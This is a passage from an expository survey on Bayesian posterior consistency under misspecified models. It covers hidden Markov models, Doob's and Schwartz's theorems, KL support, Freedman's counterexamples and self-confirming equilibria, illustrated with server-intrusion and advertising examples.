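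These swings do not shrink. The variance of the ratio in round $t$ is about $t$, so the variance of the average of the first $t$ ratios tends to one half instead of zero. In the limit the average follows the Dickman distribution, and is below 0.5 with probability 28% and above 2 with probability 9%. The expected size of the ratio stays close to 1 in every round, so a bound on the expected size would not have excluded this example, but a bound on the mean squares does.

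The failure can affect beliefs as well as averages. Suppose this candidate has a rival that assigns the right probability to outages but puts the probability of an alert at 0.9 when it is 0.5. The rival loses a steady 0.51 nats per round. The first candidate, which is right about alerts, loses 1 nat per round in expectation, so the rival fits better. But at a late round the first candidate is ahead in about 29% of histories, usually by a huge margin. The posterior keeps switching between the two candidates forever.

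An extreme case is a candidate that gives an event probability zero. In an example from the 2016 paper, a learner chooses between actions A and B, which succeed with true probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. She considers only two models, one that gives A probability 0 and B probability 3/4, and another that gives both 1/4. If she ends up always playing B, the first model describes her data perfectly, and the second has a divergence of 0.55. But if she tried A once early on and it succeeded, Bayes' rule permanently ruled out the first model, even though the frequency of A tends to zero. To exclude such cases, Esponda and Pouzo assume that any candidate that rules out a possible event has other candidates arbitrarily close to it that allow every possible event.

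### Hidden states and the whole past

So far, the distribution of the next observation has depended only on the learner's last action. With a hidden state, it depends on the whole history through the state belief. The simplest such models are *hidden Markov models*, in which an unseen state changes from round to round with fixed probabilities and each observation depends only on the current state.

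Suppose that an intruder breaks into a clean server with probability 0.1 per round, and that routine software updates remove the intruder with probability 0.2 per round. The defender only observes, and does not see the updates. In the long run, the server is compromised a third of the time. After three alerts in a row, the probability of a fourth is 64%. After two quiet rounds and then an alert, the probability of another alert is 42%, although the latest observation is the same. No fixed number of recent rounds is always enough to make the best forecast.

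The martingale argument still works here because it only compares two forecasts given the same history. But each $D_t$ now depends on two state beliefs, the true model's and the candidate's, both computed from the entire history since the first round. The average of the $D_t$ can converge to a number determined by the candidate only if the effect of the initial beliefs eventually disappears.

In the server example, two defenders who know the right model and watch the same alerts quickly reach nearly the same beliefs, even if one starts out certain that the server is clean and the other certain that it is compromised. After one round, before any alert, their odds that it is compromised are 1 to 9 and 4 to 1, which differ by a factor of 36. An alert multiplies both odds by 4 and a quiet round divides both by 4, so observations do not change this factor. The possible change of state between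 rounds shrinks it, cutting its logarithm by at least two sevenths per round, whatever the alerts. After ten more rounds the two odds differ by at most 13%. Over the whole game, the wrong initial belief can lower a defender's log-likelihood by at most about 12.5 nats, so its effect on the average over $t$ rounds goes to zero as $t$ grows.

If the server's state could never change, a defender who was wrongly certain that it was clean would stay certain. She would expect alerts in 20% of rounds but receive them in 80%, so she would lose an average of 0.83 nats of log-likelihood per round, no matter how good her model of the intruder was.

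The general results require the observations to be *ergodic*, meaning that long-run frequencies are the same in almost every history. *Nonasymptotic control of the MLE for misspecified nonparametric hidden Markov models* (2018) includes two of them. Barron showed in 1985 that, under this condition, the average log-probability per round under the true model converges. Leroux showed in 1992 that the same is true for any hidden Markov candidate with finitely many states, whether or not the data come from such a model, provided that the densities it gives to observations are not too large on average. This proviso always holds if there are only finitely many possible observations. The average log-likelihood ratio is the difference between the two averages, so it also converges, and its limit is the candidate's *divergence rate* $\bar D(\theta)$.

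### When the truth is among the candidates

The divergence rate is usually impossible to calculate, because it compares forecasts based on an infinite past. This makes it hard to check that the prior gives enough weight to candidates with a small rate. Douc, Olsson and Roueff (2016), in *Posterior consistency for partially observed Markov models*, found a way around the problem. They consider a chain of which the learner sees one component and not the other, and they assume that the true parameter is among the candidates. In the simplest version, where the parameter set is compact, they need four conditions:

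- Each candidate has exactly one stationary distribution, that is, one set of long-run frequencies that the chain preserves.
- Under each candidate, the chain can move from any combination of state and observation to any other in one round.
- Maximum likelihood works: any sequence of estimates that fit the data about as well as the truth converges to the truth.
- For every $\delta>0$, the prior gives positive weight to the candidates whose divergence from the truth would be less than $\delta$ per round if the learner could see the hidden state.

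Under these conditions, the posterior concentrates on the true parameter with probability one. This holds for any starting state of the true chain and any initial distribution the learner assumes.

The fourth condition is where the trick lies. It concerns a learner who sees everything, and her divergence is easy to calculate from the transition probabilities. To carry it over to a learner who sees only the observations, let $R_t$ be the probability the candidate gives to the complete record, states included, divided by the truth's. Let $r_t$ be the same ratio for the observations alone. Given the observations, the expected value of $R_t$ under the truth is exactly $r_t$. By Markov's inequality, the chance that $R_t$ exceeds $t^2r_t$ is at most $1/t^2$. These chances have a finite sum, so with probability one it happens only finitely many times. From some round on, then,

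$$\frac1t\ln r_t\;\ge\;\frac1t\ln R_t-\frac{2\ln t}{t}$$

The last term vanishes, so a candidate's log-likelihood falls behind the true model's by no more per round on the partial record than on the full one. In the server example, suppose a candidate puts the intruder's probability of breaking in at 0.2 instead of 0.1. If the defender could see the server's state, this candidate would fall behind by 0.024 nats per round. With only the alerts, it falls behind by at most that much per round in the long run.

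The inequality keeps the denominator of Bayes' rule from shrinking too fast. Results on maximum likelihood bound the numerator, because if estimates that fit nearly as well as the truth always end up near it, then all candidates far from the truth must fit exponentially worse. Statisticians had already proved, in great generality, that such estimates do end up near the truth when the data can identify a model's parameters. Earlier proofs of Bayesian consistency for hidden Markov models with finitely many parameters had required the sets of hidden states and parameters to be compact. Douc and colleagues require neither, though they add conditions to cover unbounded parameter sets. They apply the result to a standard model of financial returns in which the hidden state is the market's volatility.

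The conditions are more restrictive in a game. An intruder who takes one server at a time cannot go from holding no servers to holding three in one round, which breaks the second condition. That condition also fails when there is only one server and nobody ever removes him from it, and here the defender cannot learn his attack rate. The server is eventually compromised for good. After that, alerts sound in 80% of rounds whatever the rate was, so the only evidence about the rate is how long the first break-in took.

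A second theorem in the paper is meant to cover hidden Markov models in which some moves of the hidden state are impossible, provided that the influence of the starting state fades. But its condition on the prior, as stated, uses the divergence between the observations in a state drawn from the truth and those in a state drawn independently from the candidate. The prior must give weight to candidates that make this divergence arbitrarily small. In the server example there are none, since the divergence is 0.37 when the candidate is the truth and no attack rate brings it below 0.27. In effect, the theorem excludes any model in which the observations carry information about the state.

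Other papers also let the form of the observation probabilities be unknown to the learner. *Posterior consistency for nonparametric hidden Markov models with finite state space* (2013) gives conditions under which the posterior converges to the true transition probabilities and the true distribution of observations in each state. With discrete observations, it also shows that the learner's retrospective beliefs about the hidden states become correct. Vernet (2018), in *Non Parametric Hidden Markov Models with Finite State Space*, gives rates of convergence. With discrete observations and a suitable prior, the error in the predicted probabilities of short runs of observations falls like $1/\sqrt t$, apart from logarithmic factors.

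This theorem assumes that every transition of the true chain has probability at least $q>0$, so the influence of the current state dies out geometrically. Its constants depend heavily on $q$. The constant that determines how quickly the prior weight of awkward candidates must fall contains the term $10^4k^2/q^5$, where $k$ is the number of states. For the server, which has two states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, this term is four billion. The theorem describes the eventual speed, but a defender can't use it to predict what will happen in the first thousand rounds.

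### When every candidate is wrong

*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) drops the assumption that the true model is among the candidates. The data may depend on the past in any way, as long as the average log-likelihood ratio of each candidate converges to its divergence rate $\bar D(\theta)$. This condition, which information theorists call the asymptotic equipartition property, takes the place of the law of large numbers. It is restrictive for a player in a game, since the defender who switches detectors in ever longer blocks violates it.

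If the smallest divergence rate available under the prior, $\bar D_{\min}$, is finite and the prior meets some further conditions, the ratio of posterior to prior density at a candidate $\theta$ shrinks at the exponential rate $\bar D(\theta)-\bar D_{\min}$. The posterior weight of any set of candidates whose rates all exceed $\bar D_{\min}$ by a fixed margin goes to zero, as Berk showed for independent data.

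The further conditions limit how much prior weight may go to candidates whose average ratios converge slowly. Shalizi illustrates the danger with a candidate under which the record so far repeats endlessly. This candidate gives the data probability one, and so has a higher likelihood than even the true model, until its prediction turns out wrong a few rounds later. By then, another candidate fits the longer record in the same way.

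Suppose a coin is fair and the best ordinary candidate loses 0.01 nats per toss relative to the truth. Half the prior weight is on that candidate and half is on memorisers, spread evenly over all patterns of each length, with a fraction $1/t$ of their share on patterns longer than $t$. Relative to the truth, the likelihood of the memorisers as a group falls only as $1/t$, while the ordinary candidate's falls as $e^{-0.01t}$. After 1,000 tosses, the odds are about 22 to 1 in favour of the memorisers, and they keep growing, even though each memoriser has an infinite divergence rate and almost half of the surviving ones fail at each toss. To prevent this, the prior weight on patterns longer than $t$ must fall exponentially in $t$, and faster when the best ordinary candidate is worse. Shalizi requires a rate of more than $2\bar D_{\min}$. Whether a prior is good enough therefore depends on how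 wrong the candidates are, which the learner does not know.

Shalizi also bounds the error of the learner's forecasts, which mix the candidates' forecasts according to the posterior. When the forecast is of alert or no alert, he claims that in every late round the probability she gives to an alert is within $\sqrt{\bar D_{\min}}$ of the true one, so within 0.1 if the best divergence rate is 0.01. This cannot be right in general, because a divergence rate is an average over rounds. Suppose the only candidate is exactly right in 99% of rounds and gives an alert a probability of 20% instead of 80% in the rest. Its divergence rate is 0.008, but its error in that 1% of rounds is always 0.6. The bound does hold in mean square over all rounds when the log-likelihood ratios are bounded, because the mixture's average log-likelihood ratio tends to $\bar D_{\min}$ and, by the martingale law, so does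 the average divergence of its forecasts.

In his main example, the posterior looks strange even though the forecasts improve. A hidden two-state chain produces zeros and ones, with the ones always in blocks of even length. The candidate models are all Markov chains of any finite order that give every continuation positive probability. None of them can be exactly right, because whether a run of ones may end depends on the position of the last zero, which can lie further back than a chain's fixed memory reaches. But chains with longer memories do better, and their divergence rates come arbitrarily close to zero.

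There is then no best-fitting model. The posterior weight on any fixed compact set of candidates goes to zero as the posterior shifts to chains with longer and longer memories. Since the infimum of the rates is zero, the learner's forecasts become correct, at least on average over rounds. But she always wrongly believes that a single one can appear between two zeros, because all her candidates allow it.

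Shalizi needed an appendix to check the conditions for this one process. One condition, which he calls "frankly annoying", requires that the average ratios on a growing family of well-behaved candidate sets have nearly converged by the time each set is used. He admits that he chose it to close a gap in a proof. He also doubts, at least for his methods, that any condition on the prior alone could guarantee convergence when all the candidates are wrong.

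## What the prior must contain

Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior weight by the probability it gave to the data, so a candidate that starts with weight zero keeps weight zero, however well it fits the data. A small positive weight only causes a delay, equal to the logarithm of the prior odds divided by the KL gap. Prior odds of 1,000 to 1 delay the defender by 128 rounds, and odds of a million to 1 would only double that.

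With a continuum of candidates, zero weight on a single candidate does no harm, because the weight around it is what matters. If the defender's prior on the attack rate is uniform between 0 and 1, the true rate of 1/6 has zero weight before the first round and after every round. The posterior can still concentrate on every neighbourhood of 1/6, which is all that Bayesian consistency requires. The *support* of a prior is the smallest closed set that has probability one under it, and a prior has *full support* if that set is the whole candidate set.

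### Keeping the denominator up

The proof of Berk's theorem requires positive prior weight on the candidates whose divergence is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, for every $\varepsilon > 0$. These candidates keep the denominator of Bayes' rule from shrinking as fast as the numerator for worse-fitting models. Full support is meant to guarantee this weight. If the weight is zero for some $\varepsilon$, the best-fitting models have no effect on the posterior, and the learner can at most find the best of the remaining models.

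With a finite list of candidates, it is enough for the prior to put positive weight on each. Only one best-fitting candidate needs it, but the learner doesn't know in advance which one. With a compact set of parameters and predictions that vary continuously with them, neighbouring candidates usually have similar divergences, so positive weight on every neighbourhood is enough. The defender's prior is uniform over alert rates from 20% to 80%. If the true rate is 30%, rates within two percentage points of it have divergences below 0.001 and hold about 7% of the prior. The denominator, relative to the probability of the data under the true rate, is then at least about $0.07\,e^{-0.001t}$, and narrower neighbourhoods give bounds that decay even more slowly.

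The posterior for a coin's probability of heads converges to the true value if and only if the prior gives positive weight to every open interval around that value (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986, *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*). More generally, in smooth families with finitely many parameters, the posterior is consistent at the true parameter if and only if that parameter is in the prior's support.

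### Doob's theorem

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that a Bayesian learns the truth under conditions that do not restrict the prior. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution and the model is *identifiable*, meaning that different parameters give different distributions, then the posterior is consistent at every parameter in a set with prior probability one. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller 2018) gives a complete proof.

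In the proof, nature draws the parameter from the learner's prior and then generates the data. The posterior weight of any set $B$ of parameters is then a martingale, because a Bayesian's expected future posterior equals her current one. This weight stays between 0 and 1, so it converges with probability one, and its limit is the probability of $B$ given the entire infinite record. By the law of large numbers, the frequencies of events in that record determine the true distribution, which belongs to only one parameter. The limit is therefore 1 if that parameter is in $B$ and 0 if it is not. Applying this to a countable collection of neighbourhoods gives the theorem.

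The weakness of Doob's theorem is that the prior itself decides which parameters count as exceptions. The defender who is certain that the intruder attacks in at least a third of rounds satisfies the theorem's conditions. Her posterior is consistent at almost every attack rate her prior allows, but it never gets near the true rate of 1/6. *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems* (Barron, Schervish and Wasserman, 1999) gives the extreme case of a prior that puts all its weight on a single candidate. Doob's theorem still applies, although the learner is wrong whenever any other candidate is true.

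How much this matters depends on where the parameter comes from. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, considered Doob's result completely satisfactory if nature selects the parameter by a random mechanism with known probabilities. This is the case for a defender who knows how common each type of intruder is and uses those frequencies as her prior. If instead the parameter is fixed but unknown, and the prior is only a convenient way to calculate estimates, one needs to know which parameters are the exceptions.

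Miller thinks the point-mass criticism overlooks what a well-chosen prior can achieve. With finitely many parameters and a prior density that is positive everywhere, the parameter values where convergence fails have total volume zero. But he concedes that the theorem doesn't show whether any particular value is one of them, and that with infinitely many parameters the set of such values can be very large even for a prior that looks sensible.

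Doob's theorem also does not guarantee that a misspecified learner's posterior will converge. As Esponda and Pouzo point out in their 2026 survey, the martingale argument holds under the probabilities that the learner's prior implies, but the data come from a different distribution. If a coin is fair and the learner considers only 1/4 and 3/4 as possible probabilities of heads, she is certain before the first toss that her posterior will settle on one of them, but with probability one it never does.

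Doob's theorem does not automatically extend to data that are not identically distributed. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (Choi and Ramamoorthi, 2008) gives an example in which the analogue fails. Doob's argument breaks down when even an infinite record does not determine the parameter, as with the attack rate on a server from which nobody ever removes the intruder.

### Schwartz's theorem

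Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem concerns one given truth, so it avoids the problem of unknown exceptions. It replaces ordinary support with the stronger condition that the truth $p$ is in the *KL support* of the prior. This means that, for every $\varepsilon>0$, the candidates with a KL divergence below $\varepsilon$ have positive prior weight. Under this condition the denominator shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

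The second condition makes the numerator shrink exponentially. Choi and Ramamoorthi state it using the *affinity* between two distributions, $\sum_o\sqrt{p(o)\,q(o)}$, which is 1 if they are identical and smaller otherwise. A set $A$ of candidates is strongly separated from the truth if, for some $\delta<1$, every mixture of candidates in $A$ has an affinity with the truth below $\delta$. If the true alert rate is 30% and $A$ contains the candidates with rates of at least 50%, every mixture also has a rate of at least 50%, so its affinity with the truth is at most $\sqrt{0.3\times0.5}+\sqrt{0.7\times0.5}\approx0.979$.

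Let $J_A$ be the part of the denominator that comes from $A$, again relative to the truth's probability for the data. The expected value of $\sqrt{J_A}$ is $\sqrt{\mu_0(A)}$ times the affinity between the truth and the mixture over $A$ for the whole record. After any history, a learner who considered only $A$ would still be forecasting with some mixture of candidates in $A$. Each round therefore multiplies the affinity by at most $\delta$, and

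$$E\sqrt{J_A}\;\le\;\sqrt{\mu_0(A)}\;\delta^{\,t}$$

By Markov's inequality, $J_A$ falls exponentially with probability one. Since the denominator does not, the posterior weight of $A$ goes to zero.

Suppose the true alert rate is 30%. An equal mixture of a 20% and a 40% rate also gives a 30% chance of an alert in a single round, so one round's forecast does not separate the set of all rates outside 25% to 35% from the truth. That set must first be split into the rates above 35% and the rates below 25%, each of which is separated from the truth. With finitely many possible observations, a few such pieces cover everything outside any neighbourhood of the truth, and the prior then needs only KL support.

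### When full support is not enough

Suppose the defender wants to learn the probability of every possible alert count, and the count has no upper limit. Each candidate is now an infinite list of probabilities. An ordinary neighbourhood of the truth contains the candidates that give nearly the right probabilities to the counts up to some number $k$. It does not restrict higher counts, so it includes candidates that rule them out and have infinite divergence from the truth.

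Freedman gave a famous counterexample in this kind of setting in 1963. The true distribution is geometric on the positive integers with parameter 1/4, so each number is less likely than the one before by a constant factor. Freedman's prior gives positive weight to every ordinary neighbourhood of this distribution, yet with probability one the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

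A simpler prior fails in the same way. Let the true probability of $n$ alerts be $\tfrac14(\tfrac34)^{n-1}$. Half of the defender's prior weight goes to a bad candidate, $\tfrac34(\tfrac14)^{n-1}$, whose log-likelihood falls behind the truth's by an average of 2.2 nats per round. The other half goes to truncated copies of the truth. The $k$-th copy gives counts above $k$ probability zero and rescales the rest, and it has weight proportional to $e^{-2^k}$. Every ordinary neighbourhood of the truth contains all the copies from some $k$ on, so it has positive weight. But a count above $k$ eventually occurs and eliminates the $k$-th copy.

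After 100 rounds, the highest count is typically about 17. The surviving copies had a combined prior weight of roughly $e^{-131{,}000}$, while the bad candidate has lost only about 220 nats. The exponent $2^k$ at the highest count grows faster than $t$, while the bad candidate's losses grow only in proportion to $t$. So the defender becomes certain of a model that puts the average number of alerts at 1.3 when the true average is 4.

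Freedman showed in 1965 that such failures are typical in a topological sense. The pairs of truth and prior for which the posterior is consistent form a set of "first category", the topological counterpart of a set with probability zero. According to Diaconis and Freedman, Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use a prior like the one in the counterexample. Diaconis and Freedman therefore looked at priors that practising Bayesians had proposed.

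One of these concerns measuring an unknown quantity $\theta$ when the distribution of the errors is also unknown. The learner puts a normal prior on $\theta$ and a Dirichlet prior, a standard way to spread weight over all distributions, on the error distribution. The Dirichlet prior is made symmetric and centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. Diaconis and Freedman found true error distributions, with a highest peak at zero and a smaller peak on each side, for which the estimate does not converge. In large samples, it is near some wrong value $\gamma$ or near $-\gamma$, each with probability about one half. The ordinary mean or median of the measurements would converge to the truth.

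This happens because, for these error distributions, the learner weighs the data almost as if the errors were known to be Cauchy. For large samples, the posterior weight of a value $\theta$ then depends on the average of $\ln(1+(X-\theta)^2)$ over the measurements $X$. For the three-peaked errors, this average has equal minima at $\gamma$ and $-\gamma$. The learner is therefore like the one who must choose between 1/4 and 3/4 for a fair coin, even though her prior gives weight to every ordinary neighbourhood of the truth. Barron and colleagues note that this prior gives no weight to candidates with a finite divergence from the truth.

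### What KL support does and does not guarantee

Schwartz's condition is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. Esponda and Pouzo call it "essentially" necessary in their survey and credit Barron and colleagues, whose theorem proves only sufficiency. Diaconis and Freedman report a counterexample. For distributions on the integers, Dirichlet priors are consistent at every truth, but mixing one with a point mass on a certain long-tailed distribution gives a prior that is inconsistent at some truths. If the Dirichlet prior met Schwartz's condition at those truths, the mixture would meet it too and would be consistent.

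The Dirichlet prior cannot have KL support at such a truth, because the mixture would then inherit it and be consistent by Schwartz's theorem. KL support therefore gives some robustness. A prior without it may be consistent, but adding one wrong candidate can make it inconsistent. Harold Jeffreys recommended similar mixed priors for testing a specific hypothesis.

When the observations are continuous, KL support guarantees that the learner's probabilities for broad events become right, but the densities she believes in may still look nothing like the true one. In an example from Barron and colleagues, the true density is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Half of the prior weight is on smooth densities that come arbitrarily close to the uniform one in KL divergence, so KL support holds. The other half is on jagged densities. For every whole number $N$, some of these divide the interval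 into $2N^2$ equal pieces and are equal to 2 on half of the pieces and 0 on the rest.

For any $t$ observations, some jagged densities happen to equal 2 at every observed point. Only about $2^{-t}$ of the fine-grained densities do this, but each gives the data $2^t$ times the likelihood that the true density does. The likelihood of the jagged group as a whole therefore falls only like $1/t$. The smooth group has so little prior weight near the uniform density that its likelihood repeatedly drops to the order of $e^{-2\sqrt t}$, and each time the learner is almost certain that the density is jagged.

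These jagged densities succeed for the same reason as Shalizi's memorisers, and the remedy is similar. Barron and colleagues require the prior weight outside a growing collection of well-behaved densities to shrink exponentially. A defender who sees one of finitely many alert levels does not need this condition if the rounds are independent. But if she lets the intruder's strategy depend on the whole history, she may face infinitely many parameters, because each candidate then contains a separate probability for every possible history. Game theorists often handle that case by assuming a grain of truth, which means that the prior puts positive weight on the exact strategy.

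When the state is hidden, KL support has to hold for forecasts that depend on the whole past. A lemma in *Posterior consistency for nonparametric hidden Markov models with finite state space* shows that a condition on the transition and observation probabilities is enough. Suppose that a candidate's transition probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones, that its observation probabilities in each state diverge from the true ones by less than $\varepsilon$ in a suitable sense, and that no transition probability is below $q$. Under some further regularity conditions, the divergence between the observation records is eventually at most $3\varepsilon/q$ per round. For a server whose smallest transition probability is 0.1, that is $30\varepsilon$. A prior that gives weight to all such candidates keeps the denominator of the posterior from getting too small, although the bound weakens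 as the state changes more rarely.

### Bounds that hold for every sequence

Schwartz's theorem holds with probability one under a fixed truth. With finitely many outcomes, a similar result holds without assuming a truth. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1990) considers people who watch the same die and whose priors all give at least a certain weight $\varphi(\varepsilon)$ to every ball of radius $\varepsilon$. Their posteriors concentrate near the observed proportions at an exponential rate that is the same for all of them and for every possible sequence of throws. Any full-support prior meets this condition for some function $\varphi$.

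The pathwise bound of Fudenberg and colleagues does not need full support, because it requires the weight $\varphi(\varepsilon)$ only for balls around candidates in the prior's own support. The posterior concentrates on the candidates that fit the observed proportions nearly best, even if those proportions lie outside the support. With a finite list, $\varphi$ can be the smallest prior weight on the list, so giving a candidate little weight again weakens the bound by a constant factor without changing the exponential rate.

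A bound for every sequence is useful in games because the players' choices determine which situations arise. Fudenberg and David Levine used the full-support version in 1993 to show that players stop experimenting in any situation they have reached many times. A bound that held only with high probability would not have been enough, because the rare histories on which beliefs stay unsettled might be the ones that lead players to avoid the situation.

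The uniformity requires a compact support. If the learner thinks the mean of a normal distribution could be any real number, no $\varphi$ can work, because infinitely many disjoint balls would each need at least the same positive weight. Her posterior may still be consistent at every mean, but no single number of observations is enough for all of them.

### Models that are not on the list

A full-support prior excludes no model in the learner's candidate set, but it doesn't add models that the set leaves out. Suppose a player faces two opponents who secretly coordinate, so that half the time both choose A and half the time both choose B. She assumes that they choose independently, and has a full-support prior over how often each chooses A. Her best-fitting model is that each tosses a fair coin. This model gives probability one half to mismatches that never happen, and its divergence from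 the truth is $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats per round. Neither a more even prior over the independent models nor more data would lead her to the true model.

Fudenberg and colleagues list several reasons why economists study priors with such gaps. A person may assume that two variables are positively correlated. Someone who watches a game may be sure that the players have coordinated on a correlated equilibrium, in which each player follows a recommendation that it is in his interest to follow. This belief rules out many joint distributions of actions. Some of these restrictions are correct and speed up learning, but one cannot tell from the prior which ones are correct.

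### Observations that no candidate allows

Bayes' rule gives no posterior if every candidate with positive weight assigns probability zero to the data, because the denominator is then zero. This can happen even when each observation is possible under some candidate. Suppose the defender considers two possible intruders, one who sets off alerts only by day and one who sets them off only by night. After one alert by day and one by night, she has no posterior, because neither candidate allows both. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore restrict their theorem to records whose outcomes are all possible under a single candidate.

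In *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) study a player who does not know the chances of each next state given the current state and their action. As in their work on repeated games, their definition of a well-behaved learning problem requires that candidate models allowing every possible event lie arbitrarily close to any candidate. This ensures that at least one candidate can account for everything the player might see, and that a small change in behaviour cannot add models that were far from best to the set of best-fitting models.

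The requirement is separate from full support. The defender's prior over the day and night intruders has full support on her list of two, and it still fails. A uniform prior over alert rates from 0 to 1 includes the rate 0, which the first alert rules out, but this does no harm because rates just above 0 remain possible. A learner with a finite list can protect herself by adding a small chance of error to each candidate. If the day-only model allows a 1% chance of an alert at night, a night alert lowers its odds against any rival by at most a factor of 100, and it can recover by predicting later observations better.

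## Models that the observed play cannot tell apart

A defender can fail to learn the true model even when its candidate set contains that model and its prior has full support. This happens when a wrong candidate makes the same predictions as the true model in every situation that play reaches, so no observation can distinguish the two.

### Identification and self-confirming equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo distinguish two properties that depend on how often the player uses each action in the long run. *Identification* holds if all the models that fit best at those frequencies make the same predictions for every action she could take. *Weak identification* requires the same predictions only for the actions she does take.

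Weak identification can fail only if the learner is misspecified, as when she must choose between 1/4 and 3/4 as the probability that a fair coin lands heads. If the true model is among the candidates, the best-fitting models all match its predictions for the actions she takes, and can disagree only about actions she does not take.

Suppose an intruder breaks into a server every night. The defender can restore it at once, at a cost of 1, or leave it until morning. She considers two kinds of intruder: a miner, who uses the server's spare capacity at no cost to her, and a wrecker, who wipes the disk if he has until morning, which costs her 5. If she always restores the server at once, she sees the same thing whichever kind he is. The intruder is in fact a miner, so she would do better to leave him alone. But if she thinks he is a wrecker with probability $p$, leaving him alone has an expected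 cost of $5p$. Whenever $p$ is above 0.2, she restores the server, learns nothing about what he would have done, and so has the same $p$ the next night.

This is a self-confirming equilibrium. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) require each player's strategy to be a best response to his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs to be correct along the path of play. A Nash equilibrium would also require the defender to be right about what the intruder would do if left alone.

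In this example the difference does not affect what happens. If the intruder adopted the wrecker's plan, he would never get to carry it out, so nobody's payoff would change. Her belief would then be true, and the same behaviour would be a Nash equilibrium.

With three players, a self-confirming equilibrium can produce behaviour that no Nash equilibrium allows. Suppose two banks each pay 1 per night for a guard. If one guard is missing, a burglar can tell that one of the banks is unguarded, but not which, and he picks one to break into. A burglary costs an unguarded bank 1.5 and a guarded one nothing, so a bank keeps its guard only if it thinks the burglar would pick it with a probability of at least 2/3. The banks cannot both be right about this, since the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. But if each bank is 90% sure that it would be the target, both keep their guards, and they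 never observe which bank the burglar would pick.

Knowing the opponent's payoffs can rule out some of these beliefs. If the defender knows that the intruder earns money from mining and nothing from wiping disks, she has no reason to expect a wrecker. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine refine self-confirming equilibrium by letting players use what they know about opponents' payoffs to predict how those opponents would respond to a deviation.

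### When one experiment is enough

A patient defender might leave the server alone for one night to find out whether she faces a miner. Her expected loss that night is $5p-1$ higher than if she restored it. With probability $1-p$ she finds a miner, and then loses 1 less on every later night. If she values a payoff tomorrow at $\delta$ times the same payoff today, that gain is worth $\delta/(1-\delta)$. At $p=0.5$ the experiment is worthwhile if $\delta$ is above 0.75, and at $p=0.9$ only if it is above about 0.97. For any $\delta$ below 1, she never tries it if $p$ is high enough.

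Esponda and Pouzo show that under weak identification, if a forward-looking player's action frequencies converge, every action she keeps using must also be best for the current round alone. An action in use no longer changes her beliefs, so it has no value as an experiment. Another action might have such value, and in her own calculations information never has negative value. If she still prefers her usual action, its expected payoff in the current round must be at least as high. The steady states of patient players are therefore a subset of those of *myopic* players, who consider only the current round. The converse fails, since a patient defender with $p=0.5$ abandons an action that a myopic one would keep.

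### A learner who chooses her own data

The defender's single experiment settles the question for good because there are two candidates and the outcome is certain under each. More often, actions and models both vary by degrees. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study a player who has to learn the intercept and slope of a line:

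$$y_t=\alpha+\beta x_t+\varepsilon_t$$

The player chooses $x_t$ from an interval, and the noise $\varepsilon_t$ is normal with variance 1. The model is correct, and the prior over $(\alpha,\beta)$ is normal and rules out no region. In one of the paper's examples, a firm spends $x_t$ on advertising, sells $y_t$ and earns $y_t-x_t^2/2$. A myopic firm's best spending equals its current estimate of the slope, as long as that estimate lies within the interval.

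Suppose $\alpha=\beta=10$. A firm that spends 8 sells 90 on average. A candidate with intercept 26 and slope 8 also predicts 90, and so does any candidate $(a,b)$ with $a+8b=90$. In general, a candidate's divergence from the truth at spending $x$ is half the squared difference between the two predicted averages:

$$\tfrac12\big(\alpha+\beta x-a-bx\big)^2$$

This is zero whenever $a+bx=\alpha+\beta x$, so the best-fitting models at a single level of spending form a line. A firm that is certain of (26, 8) spends 8, sees the average of 90 that it expects, and earns 58 per round instead of the 60 it would earn by spending 10. It has no reason to spend 9, where it would sell 100 on average instead of the 98 it expected, and its model would lose 2 nats of log-likelihood per round relative to the true model.

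Every slope $b$ inside the allowed interval has a matching intercept, $\alpha+\beta b-b^2$, that makes it a steady state of this kind, so these steady states form a curve through the truth. In each of them the firm is certain of its beliefs, which is an extreme case. A firm that starts out uncertain will keep changing its spending as its estimates change. This variation might lead it to the truth, since two different levels of spending, each used often enough, would reveal both the intercept and the slope.

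### How much the action has to vary

Whether the firm gets there depends on the precision of its slope estimate, $V_t$, which is one divided by the posterior variance of the slope. Let $\bar x_t$ be its average spending so far and $n_t$ the number of rounds, both adjusted for the information in the prior. Then

$$V_{t+1}=V_t+\frac{n_t}{n_t+1}\,\Delta_t^2,\qquad \Delta_t=x_{t+1}-\bar x_t$$

When the firm spends exactly the average amount, it learns more about the height of the line at that point but nothing about its slope. Spending any other amount makes the slope estimate more precise, and the gain in precision is proportional to the squared difference from the average.

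Kaji and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the posterior concentrates on the truth if and only if $V_t$ grows without limit. The firm can keep varying its spending forever without meeting this condition. If the gap $\Delta_t$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, the sum of its squares reaches about 14 after a million rounds and keeps growing like $\log t$. If the gap shrinks like $1/t$, the sum stays below 1.65.

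If $V_t$ stays below some limit $V_\infty$, the firm's spending settles down and its sales forecasts at that level become correct. Its posterior for the slope converges to a normal distribution with variance $1/V_\infty$. With probability one, the mean of that distribution is not the true slope, because a normal distribution gives its own mean probability zero. The error may be small, typically about 0.1 if $V_\infty$ is 100. The firm also still knows that its estimate is uncertain, unlike the learners in earlier sections, who became sure of a wrong model.

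### Why a smooth rule stops varying

Take the myopic firm, which spends what it estimates the slope to be, and suppose its beliefs are already close to the truth. The noise in sales then moves its estimate by about $\Delta_t\varepsilon_{t+1}/V_t$. Its spending moves by the same amount, while the average hardly changes, so the next gap is

$$\Delta_{t+1}\approx\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon_{t+1}}{V_t}\Big)\Delta_t$$

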